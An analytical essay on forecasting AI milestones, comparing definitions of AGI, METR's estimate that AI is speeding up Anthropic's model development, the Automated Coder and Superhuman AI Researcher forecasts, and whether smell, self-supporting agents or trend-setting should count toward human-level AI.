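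Metaculus offers a partial comparison through its separate question about "weakly general" AI. According to The Decoder, that question replaces the robot with easier tasks, such as solving the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from pictures and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, about three years before the date for the full version. About 1,800 people had forecast the weaker milestone and 1,900 the stronger one, presumably with a large overlap. Forecasters had once expected weakly general AI by January 2026, so the date can slip even when the criteria are easier.

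Forecasts can also use the same label for different definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses "HLMI" for AI that beats people at every *cognitive* task, and its forecasters' median was 2030. A reader who saw only the label might think these forecasters and the 2023 survey disagreed by 17 years about the same event.

### How a threshold turns into years

Two people can agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still give dates nine years apart. Suppose that in 2026 an AI makes errors in 40% of its attempts at some kind of work, and that its error rate halves every three years. After t years, the error rate is

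e(t) = 40% × (1/2)^(t/3).

The error rate falls to 10% after six years and to 1.25% after fifteen. A forecaster who counts a 10% error rate as human-level will therefore say 2032, while one who requires 1.25% will say 2041. They may then argue about AI progress, although they disagree only about the definition of human-level.

The gap also depends on the pace of improvement.

| Error rate halves every | Years until 10% | Years until 1.25% | Gap |
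|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 5 | 3 years |
| 3 years | 6 | 15 | 9 years |
| 10 years | 20 | 50 | 30 years |

The stricter threshold always takes 2.5 times as long to reach, because it requires five halvings instead of two. The stricter definition therefore adds the most years for people who expect slow progress, and only a few for those who expect very fast progress. Similarly, changing "tasks" to "occupations" in the survey made the wait nearly four times as long.

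Requiring AI to do *everything* can also have a large effect. Suppose each of ten occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2040. If these chances were independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then would be only 35% (0.9¹⁰). But a general advance in AI would help with many occupations at once, so the actual chance would be higher, though it couldn't exceed 90%.

### Does "human-level" include smell?

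Most definitions of AGI leave out smell, either explicitly or by covering only mental work. *A Definition of AGI* tests ten domains, none of which is smell, even though the psychological theory behind it includes smell. That theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 that includes olfactory, tactile and kinaesthetic abilities.

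The test excludes physical abilities on the grounds that it should measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The examples given are motor skills and touch, but the same reasoning would presumably exclude smell. It isn't entirely convincing, because seeing and hearing also depend on sensors, and each counts for a tenth of the score. An AI doesn't need a good camera or microphone for those tests because the examiner can give it a file. An examiner could likewise give it a recording from an electronic nose and ask what the sensors had been near.

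A better reason to leave smell out is that it isn't one of the theory's well-supported abilities. According to *M3GIA* (2024), a test of AI models based on that theory, only nine of the 16 abilities have substantial consensus and good evidence behind them. The ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* closely match those nine, with long-term memory split in two.

Including smell could delay AGI under this definition, which requires a score of 100%. If smell were an eleventh domain with equal weight, an AI that couldn't smell but had perfect scores in the other ten would score 91%. Reaching AGI would then require machines that can handle ordinary smells, which may depend more on sensors and data collection than on better reasoning.

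Maughan, in *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell*, argues that smell may be fundamental to human-level intelligence. Signals from the nose go directly to parts of the brain that handle memory and emotion. Smell also helps people choose food, notice danger and judge one another, often without realising it. In one study, people in their seventies who sniffed essential oils twice a day for three months got better at memory tasks, while a group that played sudoku improved only at sudoku. Maughan thinks even simple chemical sensing could greatly improve AI's "world models", the internal representations of its surroundings that it uses to predict and plan.

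This is good evidence that smell matters to people, but weaker evidence that a machine needs it. Smell training may help memory because of how the human brain is wired, and an AI doesn't have to share that wiring. A more relevant experiment would train two copies of a robot's world model, one with smell data and one without, and compare how well the robot performs with each in unfamiliar kitchens. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

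We don't usually conclude that people who lose their sense of smell have lost human-level intelligence, though they may find life harder. A reader of *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, which requires AGI to have a body, similarly objected that paralysis didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. The site's author replied that Hawking had full use of his body and senses for more than two decades before his illness, and might not have made his discoveries without them. That may be true of Hawking, but AI has solved famous mathematical problems without ever having had a body. The author's stronger reply is that a system without a body can't deal with a new physical situation. That is a good reason to include physical abilities in a definition of AGI, but not necessarily smell. The site lists detecting fragrance among basic human abilities, yet its countdown reached 98% in July 2026 after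 an advance in robots' movement and dexterity.

The practical reply to Maughan is that most valued work doesn't require smell. Maughan acknowledges that most leaders in AI concentrate on skills such as reasoning, planning and language. A definition that requires an artificial nose would give a misleadingly late date to someone who wants to know when AI will transform office work. But HLMI and FAOL include work that depends on smell, so the work of perfumers, cooks and wine tasters could delay both. Machines would have to get results at least as good as people do, though they wouldn't have to smell in the same way.

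*A Definition of AGI* also leaves out most of what self-sustained operation and social influence require. It lists "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources, as a separate type that could arrive before or after AGI. Its tests cover some social skills, such as understanding what other people believe and recognising emotions in faces, but not persuading people or starting trends. We therefore can't infer from a date for AGI under this definition when to expect any of these three abilities.

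## How much of the disagreement over dates comes from different views of progress?

Different views of progress can separate forecasts by decades even when everyone uses the same definition. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project used the same computer model to forecast the same milestone, but each chose their own settings and then adjusted the result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports the resulting dates.

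| | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% points are within five months of each other, while their 90% points are 40 years apart. They nearly agree about how soon the milestone could arrive, but not about how long it might take if progress slows. All three work together and lean towards early dates, so disagreement among forecasters in general is presumably larger.

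The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

An Automated Coder could still be worse than people at some parts of the job. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) calls this stage "parity", when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the humans. It comes after "adequacy", when AIs can make at least some progress alone, and before "supremacy", when removing the humans would speed up the work. In April 2026, Cotra thought AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. She expected progress to stop within weeks if agents replaced all the researchers.

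### Extending the trends

The AI Futures Project first dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April, Kokotajlo thought the milestone would need an 80% horizon of about a year of human work. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double nearly 11 times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take until late 2029. His median forecast was mid-2028, so he must have expected the doublings to get faster.

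Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. By August, the group preferred to extrapolate from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

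t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Changing the first two moves the date by several years.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
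| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | Early 2032 |

The evidence is consistent with most of this range. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. A METR study found only 1.04–1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what its survey asked and how long people spent answering. The full computer model, which also allows AI to speed up its own development, gave Kokotajlo a date about five months earlier than the simple formula did.

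Over the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In November, all the project's forecasters concluded that the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. This was a much bigger change for Lifland than either of his earlier ones.

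### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

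METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but considers this very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

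METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

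Growth can also appear to accelerate when a total combines companies growing at different rates. Earlier in the year, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if each company kept growing at the same rate. METR's main figure avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

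### From twice as fast to 2027

Doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much in three steps.

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute three units. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2–3.
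2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers must therefore work 4–9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even holding the new pace requires more and more research work. After several months of this, Cotra's rough guess is that researchers need to be about 10 times as fast.

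Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day, rather than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks this could compound very quickly, because better models would speed up the research that produces their successors. Her third step is also a reason for caution, because progress would slow again if the uplift stopped growing.

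Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
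| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. When the forecasters also required the full model to match a much smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, it gave a date later than February.

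In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

### Why others expect it to take longer

Many people who forecast later dates accept that AI writes code quickly, but doubt that the rest of the work will speed up as much. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can raise output. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. Kwa presents this as a personal view and notes that others at METR disagree.

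The same can happen across a whole company. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that removing the tightest bottleneck speeds up work only until it reaches the next one, so most employees could feel four times as productive while the company moved only a little faster. METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how productive people felt, so its finding is a fairly good reply.

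Poor judgement is harder to fix. Halstead suggests in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "epistemics and alignment" may hold back the Automated Coder. A company can't hand a long project to an AI if it can't trust the AI's conclusions, and better technical skills may not make those conclusions more trustworthy. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at choosing experiments, but only on tasks with checkable answers. When METR tested models on designing new AI evaluations in November, its staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful.

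Collecting data and running experiments may also be slow. Lifland moves his dates later partly because synthetic data may not replace real data. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) accepts that AI has greatly accelerated research but notes that it doesn't directly supply more chips or data. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they wouldn't have got the atomic bomb in half the time, because they still needed uranium and plutonium, which took huge factories to produce.

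Another argument is that society will adopt AI slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions limit how fast a technology can spread, so AI's economic effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign them. The expert forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) also imply gradual adoption. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the forecast was made.

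Laws and public opposition could also delay AI, but the AI Futures Project deliberately leaves them out of its forecasts and assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to halt the largest training runs next year could therefore accept the whole technical argument for 2027 and still forecast 2040.

Events in 2026 have weakened some of these objections. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI apparently did so the next year, which makes it hard to argue that AI can't do original work, at least in mathematics. The objection about slow experiments is also weaker, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the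 analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But when people were asked to give away part of a £1 bonus, which is a very mild case of this, AI raised three times as much extra money as professional canvassers.

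The objections about physical data and adoption have weakened much less. Resistance to adoption has probably grown. Australia's official charts, for example, ban wholly AI-generated songs.

### Would automated research help with smell?

Automated research would probably speed up progress on predicting odour descriptors from molecular structure. Automated researchers could try thousands of model designs on existing data and work out which new molecules would be most informative to test. People would still have to sniff those molecules, but a panel can rate hundreds in a reasonable time.

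A portable device that recognises household smells is harder. The best argument for an early date is that few people have worked on the problem, so many easy improvements may remain. Automated researchers could design sensors whose readings overlap less, find better ways to correct for drift, and plan data collection so that the model learns more from each sample. If research labour became very cheap, neglected fields like smell might gain the most. A company could also pay people to carry thousands of sensors through their homes.

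On the other side, better software can't replace better sensors. Engineers have to build the sensors and expose them to real air, and they can only be sure whether a sensor drifts over six months by testing it for six months. Companies may also prefer to use their automated researchers to improve AI or make money. I lean towards the slower view for the device, because so much of the remaining work is physical.

 

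### Reliability, customers and public taste

An agent that supports itself must be reliable and have customers. Automated research should help with reliability, since AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make agents that recover from mistakes and keep accurate records. Automated research could also make computing cheaper. If the agent Sami's costs fell from $15 a day to $1, a few small sales a week would cover them.

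A better agent might find customers that Sami and Kai missed, but it would still face identity checks and equally capable competitors. The strongest argument for an early date is that the milestone requires only one success. An owner can legally provide a bank account, and one agent with a good niche could support itself even if thousands of others failed. An early date therefore seems more plausible for the first self-supporting agent than for self-support becoming common.

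For cultural trends, the optimistic argument relies on the number of attempts an AI can make. Suppose each idea an AI posts has a one-in-a-million chance of catching on. After a million independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Better models could also learn to predict what people will copy, and AI is already good at persuading people one at a time.

But people's attention is limited. If AIs posted a thousand times as many ideas, each might get a thousandth of the attention, and the expected number of trends wouldn't change. People may also avoid ideas they know came from AI, and technical research can't easily change that preference. Preferences can change quickly, though, and teenagers who grow up with chatbots may not care where a joke came from. This makes the date for a trend especially uncertain in both directions.

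### Agreeing on coding and differing on smell

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI give early dates for AGI but late dates for AI transforming the physical world. To bring out the difference, she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make each year.

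Different views of progress matter a great deal for forecasts about smell. Suppose several forecasters agree that AI will automate research at the start of 2028, and that a portable smelling device would then be 20 years away at the pace of research before automation.

| Speed of sensor research after 2028 | Device arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 times the old pace | 2030 |
| Twice the old pace | 2038 |
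| 1.25 times the old pace | 2044 |
| No change | 2048 |

These forecasters agree completely about coding and about what counts as smelling, but their dates differ by up to 18 years. They could disagree even more about trends, because some might expect people to adopt AI's ideas within a year and others might expect that never to happen.

The three abilities don't seem to predict one another well. Even within smell, success at predicting odor descriptors hasn't led to electronic noses that work in unfamiliar places. Within social influence, success at persuasion hasn't led to a fashion that an AI launched without help. Sustained operation and self-support are more closely linked, since an agent that often needs people to step in will struggle to run a business, but an agent could also run for a year without faults and not find a customer.

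### Is a missed milestone evidence against early AGI?

How much a milestone should change someone's AGI forecast depends on how much more likely the milestone would be if AGI were close. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI, as defined by the expert panel, which excludes physical work, will arrive by the end of 2030. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how that person should update at the end of 2029.

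| Milestone by the end of 2029 | Chance if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Chance of AGI by 2030 if the milestone is missed | If it is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable device matches people at household smells | 20% | 5% | 46% | 80% |
| Agent runs a shop for 90 days without rescue | 70% | 20% | 27% | 78% |
| AI starts a trend without its owner's help | 15% | 10% | 49% | 60% |

Missing the smell milestone barely changes the forecast for AGI, because the device would probably be late whether AGI is near or far off. Meeting it would be much stronger evidence, since rapid progress on sensors would suggest that AI was already speeding up physical research. Success and failure at running a shop are both informative, because the work uses the planning, memory and judgement that most office jobs require. Repeated failures by the best models would be a good reason to expect AGI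 later.

The answer changes if AGI has to include all physical work, because slow progress on smell could then delay AGI. If AI automated its own research in 2028 but nobody had a good electronic nose by 2035, that would be evidence against rapid progress in the physical world, but not against the 2028 date for automated research.

### What would change people's minds?

People who expect automated research in 2027 should move their dates later if Anthropic's models go back to improving at their earlier rate while its staff still report huge speed-ups, since that would suggest that other bottlenecks were limiting progress. They should also do so if benchmark scores keep rising through 2027 but the models still can't design a useful evaluation or finish a long project to a professional standard.

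Sceptics should move their dates earlier if AI agents improve a leading model over several months without human researchers, and outsiders with full access to the evidence confirm it. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

For smell, a good test would be whether physical projects start finishing well ahead of schedule. If the teams in ARIA's four-year programme collected a million useful samples in one year, or used AI to design a sensor that stayed accurate for months, even people who doubt that AI can speed up physical research should forecast earlier dates. A new record in coding would be much weaker evidence for them.
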